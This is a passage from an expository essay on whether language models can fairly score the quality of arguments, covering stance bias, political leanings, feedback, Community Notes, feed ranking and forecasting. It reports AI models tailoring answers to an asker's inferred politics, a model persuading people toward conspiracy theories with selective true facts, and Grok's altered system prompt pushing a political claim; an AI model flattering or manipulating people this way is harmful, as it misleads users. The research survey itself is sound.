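Averaging the ratings of different models, like averaging those of different people, doesn't remove a bias they all share. In Germani and Spitale's study, the average of the four models' ratings would still have shown about 11 points less agreement with texts on international politics when they were attributed to Chinese authors.

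A statistical correction can also estimate how much a grader rewards extra words and subtract that amount. Yann Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a test that ranks chatbots, and the correlation between its ranking and one from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. In that test each chatbot answers 805 questions, so errors on single answers largely cancel out. But with letters, the same correction could take marks from a writer who used an extra hundred words to answer the objection about journey times.

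## Whether models give higher scores to conclusions they favour

An argument's conclusion could affect its score, just as its length or its author's name can. This effect is harder to test for, because a grader has to use some of its beliefs to grade at all. A language model may not have beliefs as people do, so "belief" here means an answer the model gives consistently when asked the same question several times and in different words.

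A grader should use its own beliefs when judging acceptability. If a letter claimed that crashes at 50 kilometres an hour kill fewer pedestrians than crashes at 30, a grader that knew this was false should mark it down. When judging relevance and sufficiency, the grader should take the premises as given, though it still needs background knowledge, such as how rarely pedestrians die in small towns. Its own view on lowering the speed limit should make no difference, and the mayor's fraud is irrelevant whichever side brings it up.

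The line is less clear when the conclusion is about what to do. A model that gives safety more weight than the residents do might score letters for a lower limit generously without making a logical error. An editor would still want to know this, because the model's values would be determining which letters ranked highest.

### The stance-swap test

To run a stance-swap test, a tester collects pairs of arguments for opposite conclusions, matched as closely as possible in quality. The model scores each argument separately, and the tester averages the differences:

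D = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ is the score of the argument in pair i for the conclusion the model favours, and bᵢ is the score of the other argument in the pair. The tester has to ask the model for its view first. Otherwise the test can show only that the model gives higher scores to arguments for, say, lower speed limits, not that its scores follow its beliefs.

Suppose a model scores the local sufficiency of each letter in 100 pairs about the speed limit, on a scale from 1 to 3. The mean difference within pairs, D, is 0.20, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √100 = 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. This excludes zero, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

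An average over many issues can hide a grader's slant on individual ones. If a grader favours the left by 0.4 points on climate change and the right by 0.4 on taxes, a test that codes every pair as left against right will give a D of zero. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) notes the same weakness in its own measure of models' political bias, where a score near zero can mean either neutrality or inconsistency. Reporting D for each issue avoids this problem.

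Missing scores can also distort D. If a grader refuses to score the crudest letters on one side, that side's average goes up. Refusals are common on political subjects. Seven of the ten models that Pate and colleagues tested gave too few answers for at least one of their four experiments.

### Why a gap may not be bias

D includes any real difference in quality between the two sets of arguments. If Δq is the average difference that a perfect grader would find, and β is the model's slant, then

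D = Δq + β

In the example, the letters for a lower limit might be better by 0.20, which would leave no slant. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) shows how a difference in quality can look like slant. Models' praise for news sources at first seemed to fall as the sources leaned further right. Once the analysis accounted for how trustworthy each source was, the pattern was less simple, and trustworthiness predicted praise more strongly than ideology did for all but one model. But someone had to rate the sources' trustworthiness, and those ratings could also be slanted.

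Making Δq zero is difficult because opposite conclusions seldom have equivalent evidence. An argument for a lower speed limit might cite deaths in crashes and an argument against it might cite longer journeys, but nobody can say that these premises are equally strong without weighing safety against time. Mirroring the wording doesn't always solve this. "The next town lowered its limit, and no pedestrian has died there since" can be mirrored by changing "lowered" to "raised". But given how speed affects crashes, a grader could fairly require more evidence before concluding that higher limits are safe. The reordered political arguments that Deans-Browne and Singmann gave to people are more closely matched, because both versions contain essentially the same sentences.

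When one model writes the arguments for both sides, the two sides can differ in quality. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models argue both for and against their own views on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. GPT-5-chat then compared each model's arguments for the two sides without being told which model had written them or what that model's view was. For all four models, it more often picked the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. If those judgements were right, conclusions that a model rejects would look better supported in a test set written by that model.

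There is a way to learn something without settling Δq. If two graders score the same pairs, Δq is the same for both and drops out when we subtract:

D₁ − D₂ = β₁ − β₂

Suppose a panel of parents has a D of 0.5 in favour of lower limits, a panel of commuters has −0.1, and the model has 0.2. The model is then halfway between the two panels. An editor may find this comparison more useful than an argument about which letters were truly better, though it doesn't prove that the model is unbiased.

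### Models as judges of contested questions

There is little direct evidence on whether models give higher scores to conclusions they favour. The closest studies have models judge both sides of disputed questions, but none of them both scores cogency with a rubric and compares the scores with the model's own views.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people disagree on, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Five models, all now old, first answered the questions directly and could reply "debatable" or something similar. Each model then wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy of the same model judged the two cases. In one version, the judge compared the cases and could call a tie. In another, it scored each case separately from 0 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy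 and depth.

The models were usually neutral when they answered directly, but on every set of questions, all five were much less neutral when they compared two cases. The results were more mixed when they scored each case separately, though all five still took sides more often on controversial questions and matters of taste. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that neutral answers can be a "facade" that disappears when a model acts as judge.

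The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two short texts on a disputed question can differ in quality, so a fair judge should sometimes prefer one. Even an unbiased judge may rarely give ties. If it were equally likely to score each text 7, 8 or 9, independently of the other, the scores would match only a third of the time. The researchers also tried replacing the texts with bare answers such as "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o gave these very low scores and became extremely neutral. A favoured conclusion evidently added little to the score by itself, although scores near the bottom of the scale leave little room for a gap.

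In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates on 145 questions, with instructions to be objective. In one format, different pairs of models debated each question, with both models arguing both sides. The judge saw the arguments in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side. Random verdicts would average about 58%, because they rarely split exactly 12 to 12.

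The judge's choice therefore depended heavily on which side was being argued, whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they didn't measure those beliefs. Some of the questions also came from a collection that includes moral choices with a fairly clear answer, and a fair judge will keep choosing the same side if it really is easier to defend.

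The debaters also won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues attribute this to models arguing more persuasively for their own beliefs. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs and favoured conclusions it already accepted. But in GPT-5-chat's comparisons, the arguments against the debaters' beliefs did better, which is hard to explain if it was favouring conclusions that models tend to share. Perhaps a judge relies on its beliefs more when it has to choose an answer than when it has to say which text is clearer or more relevant. If so, detailed rubrics could reduce the influence of a judge's beliefs, but the two experiments used different judges and neither measured the judge's beliefs.

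*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of matched texts to test reward models, which score text so that developers can train chatbots to write whatever scores well. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, with instructions to keep style and length similar. All three published reward models in the test gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

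Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data such as science questions and everyday facts. They removed the little political content they found, but in 11 of 12 cases the models still scored the left-leaning statements higher. The lean was strong for climate change and for labour unions in at least one of the two sets of models, and it reversed for taxation in both. Better agreement with the science might explain some of the gap on climate, but this explanation is less convincing for unions.

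Many of these statements are opinions given without reasons, such as that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens, so their scores don't show how the model would score arguments for them. The study does show that a model can come to prefer one side through training that nobody intended to be political.

Logic puzzles test more directly whether a conclusion affects a judgement of the reasoning. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), most of the 14 models were better at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises when the logically correct answer matched common sense. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) cites earlier studies with similar results. Models, like people, can therefore accept a bad inference because its conclusion is believable. But the conclusions in these puzzles are usually plainly true or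 false, and the effect could be smaller for conclusions people disagree about.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) found little sign of political favouritism in two models used as judges. The models rated whether pairs of responses about international conflicts treated countries inconsistently, and hiding which countries were involved changed the ratings only slightly. They were grading fairness, though, and a model might be more careful to be fair in that task than in others.

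### Political leanings depend on the instrument

Far more research has examined where models stand politically. The results vary with the method, and researchers have not agreed on one. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that political bias has no agreed definition either.

Political questionnaires usually place models on the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the questions that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer for Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. The models clustered to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler found no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones.

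Barmettler also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using a short official summary of each. One model refused nearly every time. The other eight had agreed most with the left on the questionnaire, where their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte more than with the Social Democrats, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it would vote, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

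Part of the explanation may be that the models tend to reject change. Left-wing parties recommend a yes more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less, even if it has not become more conservative on principle. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A grader with this habit might give lower scores to letters that argue for either raising or lowering the speed limit, and a test that compared only left-wing with right-wing positions could miss this.

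Other studies find a left lean even in concrete tasks. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures slant when models help with writing, found that all the models it tested leaned towards Democratic voters' positions on 20 issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 32 models vote as judges in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and placed every model to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A model to the left of both could still be a centrist, but the result suggests that asking for a concrete decision doesn't always remove the lean.

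Models' answers also depend on what the asker says about their own politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

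Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable, but the shift in the answers is clear. A newspaper that mentions its conservative readership in the grading prompt might therefore get different scores from one that doesn't.

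Where the political centre lies also depends on who is scoring. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) used three models to score political responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). To check the judges, they included one left-leaning response, one right-leaning and one meant to be balanced. These scored 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 on average, so the judges placed the balanced response somewhat to the left.

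This could reflect the judges' politics, but one response is very little evidence, and whoever wrote it may have misjudged the centre. The rubric may also be responsible. It adds up ten traits, and appears to count "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative. A balanced response will nearly always show more pragmatism than certainty, so even a judge with no politics could place it on the left.

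Models can also disagree about what counts as taking a position. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two model judges gave the same label to 93.9% of answers. They agreed least on climate change, at 88.6%, where their disagreements were often about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact is a political stance. Anthropic also uses model graders when it tests its models with paired requests from opposite political sides. According to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them looked helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

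### From a leaning to a score

A model with a political leaning can still grade fairly, just as a teacher can vote for one party and give top marks to a good essay supporting the other. The leaning biases the model's scores only if the model identifies which side an argument is on, shows the same leaning under the grading prompt, and gives higher scores to arguments that match it.

Current models can easily tell which political side an argument comes from. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 models place arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, on a scale from left to right. The best model's ranking agreed closely with people's (alpha = 0.86). Hiding an author's name therefore won't hide the author's politics. It is less certain whether models' own political leaning carries over to grading, since it varies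 so much between questionnaires and referendums and with who is asking.

The last step is the least studied, though some experiments measure how arguments change models' positions. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 disputed issues. The models often had firm positions before seeing any arguments, with at least 95% of answers taking the same side in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Arguments still shifted every model's position on many issues, and mostly the same arguments worked on different models. On some issues, even one-sided arguments had no effect. In one case, arguments against banning TikTok made a small Llama model 12% more favourable to a ban.

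Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found similar shifts in four models. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), Mistral's average answer to a set of political claims was −0.28. The average rose to 0.79 when the prompt included an argument for the claim and fell to −0.58 when the prompt included an argument against it. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports that such arguments steer models' answers, and proposes studying whether the size of the change could indicate how convincing or sufficient people would find an argument.

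Grading arguments this way would tend to favour those against the model's own view. If a model already supports a policy in 95 runs out of 100, an argument for the policy can add at most 5 runs, while an argument against it can take away 95. How easily a model changes its answer also doesn't show what D would be, because a model that changes easily may just be agreeing with whatever it read last, and one that never changes may still give high scores to good arguments for the other side.

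### Are people any fairer?

Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people also favour their own side. We can't say whether models do better, because the studies of models used different texts, questions and measures. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to give people and models the same pairs and rubric, and ask both for their own views.

Even if each model has a smaller bias than most people, models' biases may be more alike. In Barmettler's study, leading models from different families agreed with one another on the questionnaire slightly more than politicians in the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%). An editor can recruit people from both sides so that their biases partly cancel. Suppose every reader on a panel scores their own side's letters one point too high relative to the other side's. If 60% of the panel favour lower limits and 40% oppose them, the panel's average slant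 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. A model with a slant of 0.2 points would shift the ranking as much as this panel of much more biased readers, and adding similar models wouldn't reduce the slant.

A model's bias should be easier to measure than a person's. A person who scores both letters in a pair may notice the match and adjust the second score, while a model can score each letter in a separate request. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, estimating D to within 0.05 points takes about 1,000 pairs. A model could score those 2,000 letters cheaply, and again after every change to the prompt. Most of the work would be writing the pairs and persuading people on both sides that they match.

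## Whether scoring arguments could improve public debate

Even a grader with no slant would improve public debate only if its scores led people to argue better or to believe fewer false things. It could improve people's arguments without reducing their false beliefs.

### The case for scoring

Readers have no time to check most of the arguments they meet, and an argument can spread for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Forethought, a group that researches how societies could handle advanced AI, describes in *Design Sketches* (2025) how AI could change this. It argues that the current system often rewards "confidence and spiciness over accuracy". Pundits whose bold predictions turn out wrong can make new ones. If software could check nearly everything cheaply, people who mislead the public would be more likely to face consequences.

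The proposal closest to argument grading is "rhetoric highlighting". Software would identify a text's explicit and implied claims, compare them with the text's cited sources, and highlight sentences that persuade by misleading, for example through selective quotation, a hidden assumption or a fallacy. Each highlight would come with a one-line explanation, and writers could run the same check before publishing. Forethought estimates that a person reads about 600 sentences in an hour. Checking them with five model requests per sentence and 1,000 tokens per request would take three million tokens and cost at least a dollar, perhaps hundreds. Few people would pay that for their own reading, but a newspaper could check an article once for all its readers.

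Forethought also proposes testing AI models for "epistemic virtues". Some tests, similar to stance-swap tests, would change the organisation or ideology behind a position and check whether the model's answer changes. Others would check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it tells users what they want to hear. A test of "pedantic mode" would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and penalise any statement that could be read as saying something false. The results would help people choose a model to grade arguments.

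Forethought mainly hopes to give people more reason to be honest. A lie stands out and is worth exposing when most public statements are honest, but once lying is common, nobody bothers to punish it and it continues. Easier checking might move a society from widespread lying to widespread honesty. This is plausible, but a trial with a few thousand people can't show it, because the norms of the society around them stay the same. Forethought also thinks AI could make matters much worse.

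### Private feedback to a writer

Giving feedback that only the writer sees requires the least of a grader. It doesn't matter much if the grader is harsh or can't compare one writer with another, and the writer can ignore a bad suggestion. But the criticisms have to be right often enough to be worth reading, and changes that raise the score also have to improve the argument.

The best-known early trial, published by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in 2023, measured satisfaction and civility more than reasoning. Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted online in pairs, and in some pairs GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase a message. The partners of people who received these suggestions reported better conversations and were more willing to give opponents a hearing, but views on gun control didn't shift.

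*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) is closer to argument quality. Participants wrote a note, and GPT-4 argued against it, supported it or stayed neutral. The writers had seven minutes to revise, and a separate group judged the notes. The paper reports that the feedback helped and attributes this to the writers' engagement with counterarguments, which would count towards global sufficiency in the 2017 taxonomy.

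Separate human judges matter when the model that gives feedback also scores the results. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled each draft comment as humble, arrogant or neutral and suggested a rewrite. The study also used GPT-4.1's labels to compare the comments people finally posted. The scores could therefore rise without any real improvement, as they could in Google DeepMind's experiment with a chatbot that prompted reflection.

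Trials in education suggest the gains are real but small. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises one in which model feedback improved students' revisions by 0.19 standard deviations over no feedback. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with feedback would outscore one without it about 55% of the time. In another trial, adapting feedback to the student improved the quality of justifications compared with fixed feedback, but accounted for less than 2% of the variation. It is unclear whether the gains last. In one programming course, students who had received model feedback still worked faster after the researchers switched it off, while in another almost all the benefits disappeared.

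### Notes shown to readers

A note beside a post has to be right about that particular post, because a mistake misleads readers and embarrasses the author. It also has to seem fair to people who agree with the post, or they will dismiss it.

X's Community Notes tries to meet the second condition by having volunteers propose and rate short notes on misleading posts. An algorithm displays the notes that raters who usually disagree with each other find helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that models also write notes but that only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers on those terms in September 2025.

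AI writers soon became a large part of Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's own AI writer. Over four weeks in June 2026, this writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful enough to display. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

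People still decide which notes appear, but models filter much of what people get to rate. The AI writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest of its four main feeds but submitted notes on only 8,981 of those posts, of which 946 ended up with a helpful note. The models that filter the drafts are graders of a kind, but they mostly predict what raters will find helpful, which is not the same as what is true or well argued. Some evidence suggests that the raters' standard works. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, though both mainly concern notes written by people.

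Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the other cases. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, a gap due at least partly to the AI notes tending to arrive later and so collecting fewer ratings.

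Raters also complained more often that AI notes weren't needed. On posts with both kinds of note, 37% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes included this complaint, compared with 26% for human notes. Raters often made it when the model had corrected a joke, satire or a personal opinion. That is a bad sign for tools that would comment on ordinary political argument, which is full of opinions.

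Li and Bakker measured how helpful raters found the notes, not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Community Notes also deals mainly with factual claims, so its success is little evidence of how well notes would work if they pointed out irrelevant premises or insufficient evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a report from a competition for debating systems, warns that model judges can agree on a reply because it appears convincing, even when the evidence doesn't support it.

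### Ranking posts

A platform that ranks posts needs only their order to be right. It can tolerate random errors, since each reader sees many posts, but a systematic error would push down the same people or opinions every day. The order also has to stay right after writers learn what raises a post's rank.

In the 2024 "Habermas Machine" experiments at Google DeepMind, one model drafted statements meant to express a group's shared view, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a winning statement. Participants preferred it to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The study measured satisfaction and agreement, which don't show whether a statement is true.

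In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each political post to a model, which checked it for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as polarising. For a week, the extension moved such posts down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them to the feeds of others.

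Participants who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are small and only just statistically significant, though the researchers compare them to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. People reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards. The trial measured hostility and mood rather than argument quality, which can be poor in a polite post and high in an angry one.

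The results also complicate the claim that platforms reward bad argument. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger and longer trial, randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to one of five ranking algorithms or to the platforms' usual order. It ran for six months during and after the 2024 election, and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Ranking by something like argument quality is also technically possible. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people reorder their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But no trial seems to have ranked a feed by cogency and checked what readers believed afterwards.

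### Measurement, and a test against the truth

Researchers who use scores to compare groups can tolerate random errors on single texts. But the scores have to measure what the researchers say they measure, and the case for scoring is most open to doubt on this point.

Arguments that score higher do not necessarily lead to truer beliefs. A cogent argument needs premises that people are entitled to accept, but some of those premises are false. For example, a letter that relied on a reliable newspaper's report that nobody died in the next town would be just as cogent if the report were wrong. A terrible argument, like the one about slow cars weighing less, can also have a true conclusion.

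Most public arguments can't be checked against a known answer, so it is hard to test whether arguments that score well are more likely to be right. Forecasts are an exception because people can explain a prediction and later see whether it came true. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a geopolitical tournament held from 2011 to 2015. For about $400, they had GPT-4o score every explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty features, such as statistical reasoning, over-simplification and extreme confidence.

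The researchers measured a forecast's error with the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance would have an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened. If other forecasters' typical estimate was 60%, that estimate's error would be 0.16, so this person's error would be 0.12 lower.

A statistical model then combined the features into one score, which had a correlation of 0.19 with how far a forecast beat the crowd. The correlation with accuracy rose to 0.51 when the researchers averaged over each person's forecasts in a season. Luck explains much of the difference, since even a perfectly judged 10% forecast will look bad one time in ten.

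Human readers had also rated some of the explanations, in the tournament's last season and in a separate study with questions that resolved in 2025. The table shows how each kind of score correlated with accuracy.

| | Model-based score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Forecasters, tournament | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 study | 0.16 | 0.19 |
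| Forecasters, 2025 study | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The model-based score did better in three of the four comparisons, although the gap for forecasters in the tournament could be due to chance. The tournament's human raters were swayed by length. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, a measure that had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

This is good evidence that written reasoning contains some information about who is right, and that a model can extract it. It is weaker evidence for scoring cogency, because the researchers chose the weight of each feature to predict accuracy in earlier forecasts. A newspaper has no record of which letters turned out to be true, so it couldn't tune its grader this way.

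The scores were also much better at finding bad forecasts than at finding the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament's forecasts into nine equal groups by score, average performance against the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Keeping only the 10 or 20 best-scored forecasts out of 30 on a question did little to improve the crowd's overall prediction. If the same is true of public arguments, scores would be more useful for spotting the weakest comments than for choosing which one to show first.

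A forecaster's accuracy in one season was an even better predictor of their accuracy in the next, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the score based on their explanations. This favours another of Forethought's proposals, a public record of how often people's claims and predictions have proved correct, at least for people who make claims that others can check.

### Persuasion for and against the truth

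Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but many people who argue in public only want to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when the aim is to persuade. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the change in belief is a fair measure of accuracy. The table shows the first three experiments, which used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief from 0 to 100.

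| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model wasn't instructed to be accurate, it moved people towards the theories about as far as it moved others away from them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first). But across all four experiments, participants gave the model better overall evaluations when it argued against a theory, counting only conversations in which it followed its instructions.

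In all three experiments, most of the claims made in support of the conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A grader that checked each premise separately would pass such an argument. The grader would also have to detect what was missing, which is part of judging sufficiency, the test older models did worst on.

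The same experiments also support the defenders of scoring. Telling the model to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them. If true conclusions usually have better evidence available, a grader that penalises false premises should favour them on average, even though it will misjudge some arguments. Debunking also had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where participants wrote mock social media posts. It cut the proportion willing to share a post supporting their theory by 24 percentage points, while arguing for the theory raised it by at most 9, depending on the model.

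Defenders can add that people do respond to evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models talk with 2,193 American adults who believed conspiracy theories. The models tried to talk some participants out of their beliefs and discussed something unrelated with the others for comparison. The researchers then varied the persuasive conversations one feature at a time. The models still reduced belief in the theories when the researchers told participants that the model wanted to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the model's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

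That reply supports giving people better arguments more than showing them scores. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a conversation about new theories on the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. A fixed list of information lowered it by only about 1 point. A single tailored message worked well in the other study, so the effect may depend on whether the evidence answers the reader's own reasons. A label that gives a letter 1 out of 3 for sufficiency contains no evidence, so it would probably need at least a sentence explaining what is missing.

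### Whether people would ignore, resent or over-trust the scores

Forethought says its tools would do the most good if many people used them, but concedes that most people won't care enough to seek them out. It suggests building them into platforms and browsers, or giving them to journalists and other experts whose work reaches the public. It also expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them badly.

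Some readers seem likely to resent low scores on arguments they like. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants found the model less collaborative when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one (0.41 against 0.83, on a scale from −2 to 2). They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so debunking implied that their judgement was off, much as a low score would. Reranking avoids this because most people don't notice it. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

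Trusting the scores too much may be the bigger problem. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a model. In the first four conversations, some participants got a model that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, either model could argue for either answer, so the researchers could see how much people relied on it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, so without feedback people evidently couldn't tell a reliable model from an unreliable one.

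Readers would rarely learn whether an argument's score was right, because nobody publishes the correct sufficiency score for a letter about speed limits. Showing them arguments as well as a verdict may help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw only a model's guess at the answer to a question were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who also saw model-written arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, and they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. An editor could similarly print the best objection to a letter beside it, instead of a grade.

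## How a widely used grader could entrench its makers' views

Editors choose which letters to print, even if they print the best objection beside each one. If most outlets left that choice to one model, its slant would affect what a whole country reads. The slant could come from the people who labelled the data, whoever wrote the rubric, the model's training, its owner or a government. It could then grow as writers and later models adapted to the scores. Researchers have documented parts of this process, but other parts are supported only by argument.

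### Labels, rubrics and training

There is good evidence that the labels come from a narrow group. Few of the datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed had raters chosen for balance. In 18 of them, raters were chosen partly because they agreed with experts, which leaves out people with other standards. If such a group leans to one side politically, a grader trained on its labels should learn the same slant, though this is an inference.

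Evidence shows that the choice of rubric changes who ranks highest, just as older norms of discourse favour practised speakers. The long-run effect is more speculative. If one newspaper favours calm, general reasoning, people who argue from experience can write to another, but if every newspaper used the same rubric, these people would do badly everywhere and might give up.

Training can add a slant that nobody intended. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models which of two applicants for a job to call back. They varied the name and graduation year on one application to signal race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want.

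Post-training made the models better at picking applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job, but it also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants that all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share varied from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction.

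The companies probably didn't all set out to disadvantage older workers. For one family of models, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to the step in which a model learns from example answers. The same step did the most to improve the model's choices, so a developer who checked only the quality of those choices would have missed the bias. The study shows that separate companies can introduce the same bias by accident, but not that this happens with arguments. Fulay and colleagues' reward models did, however, pick up a political lean from training on mostly apolitical facts.

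### Instructions from an owner

A model's owner can change its behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its policies. It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

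If xAI's account is right, its owner didn't order the change. That is not very reassuring, because it would mean an employee or anyone else with access could make such a change.

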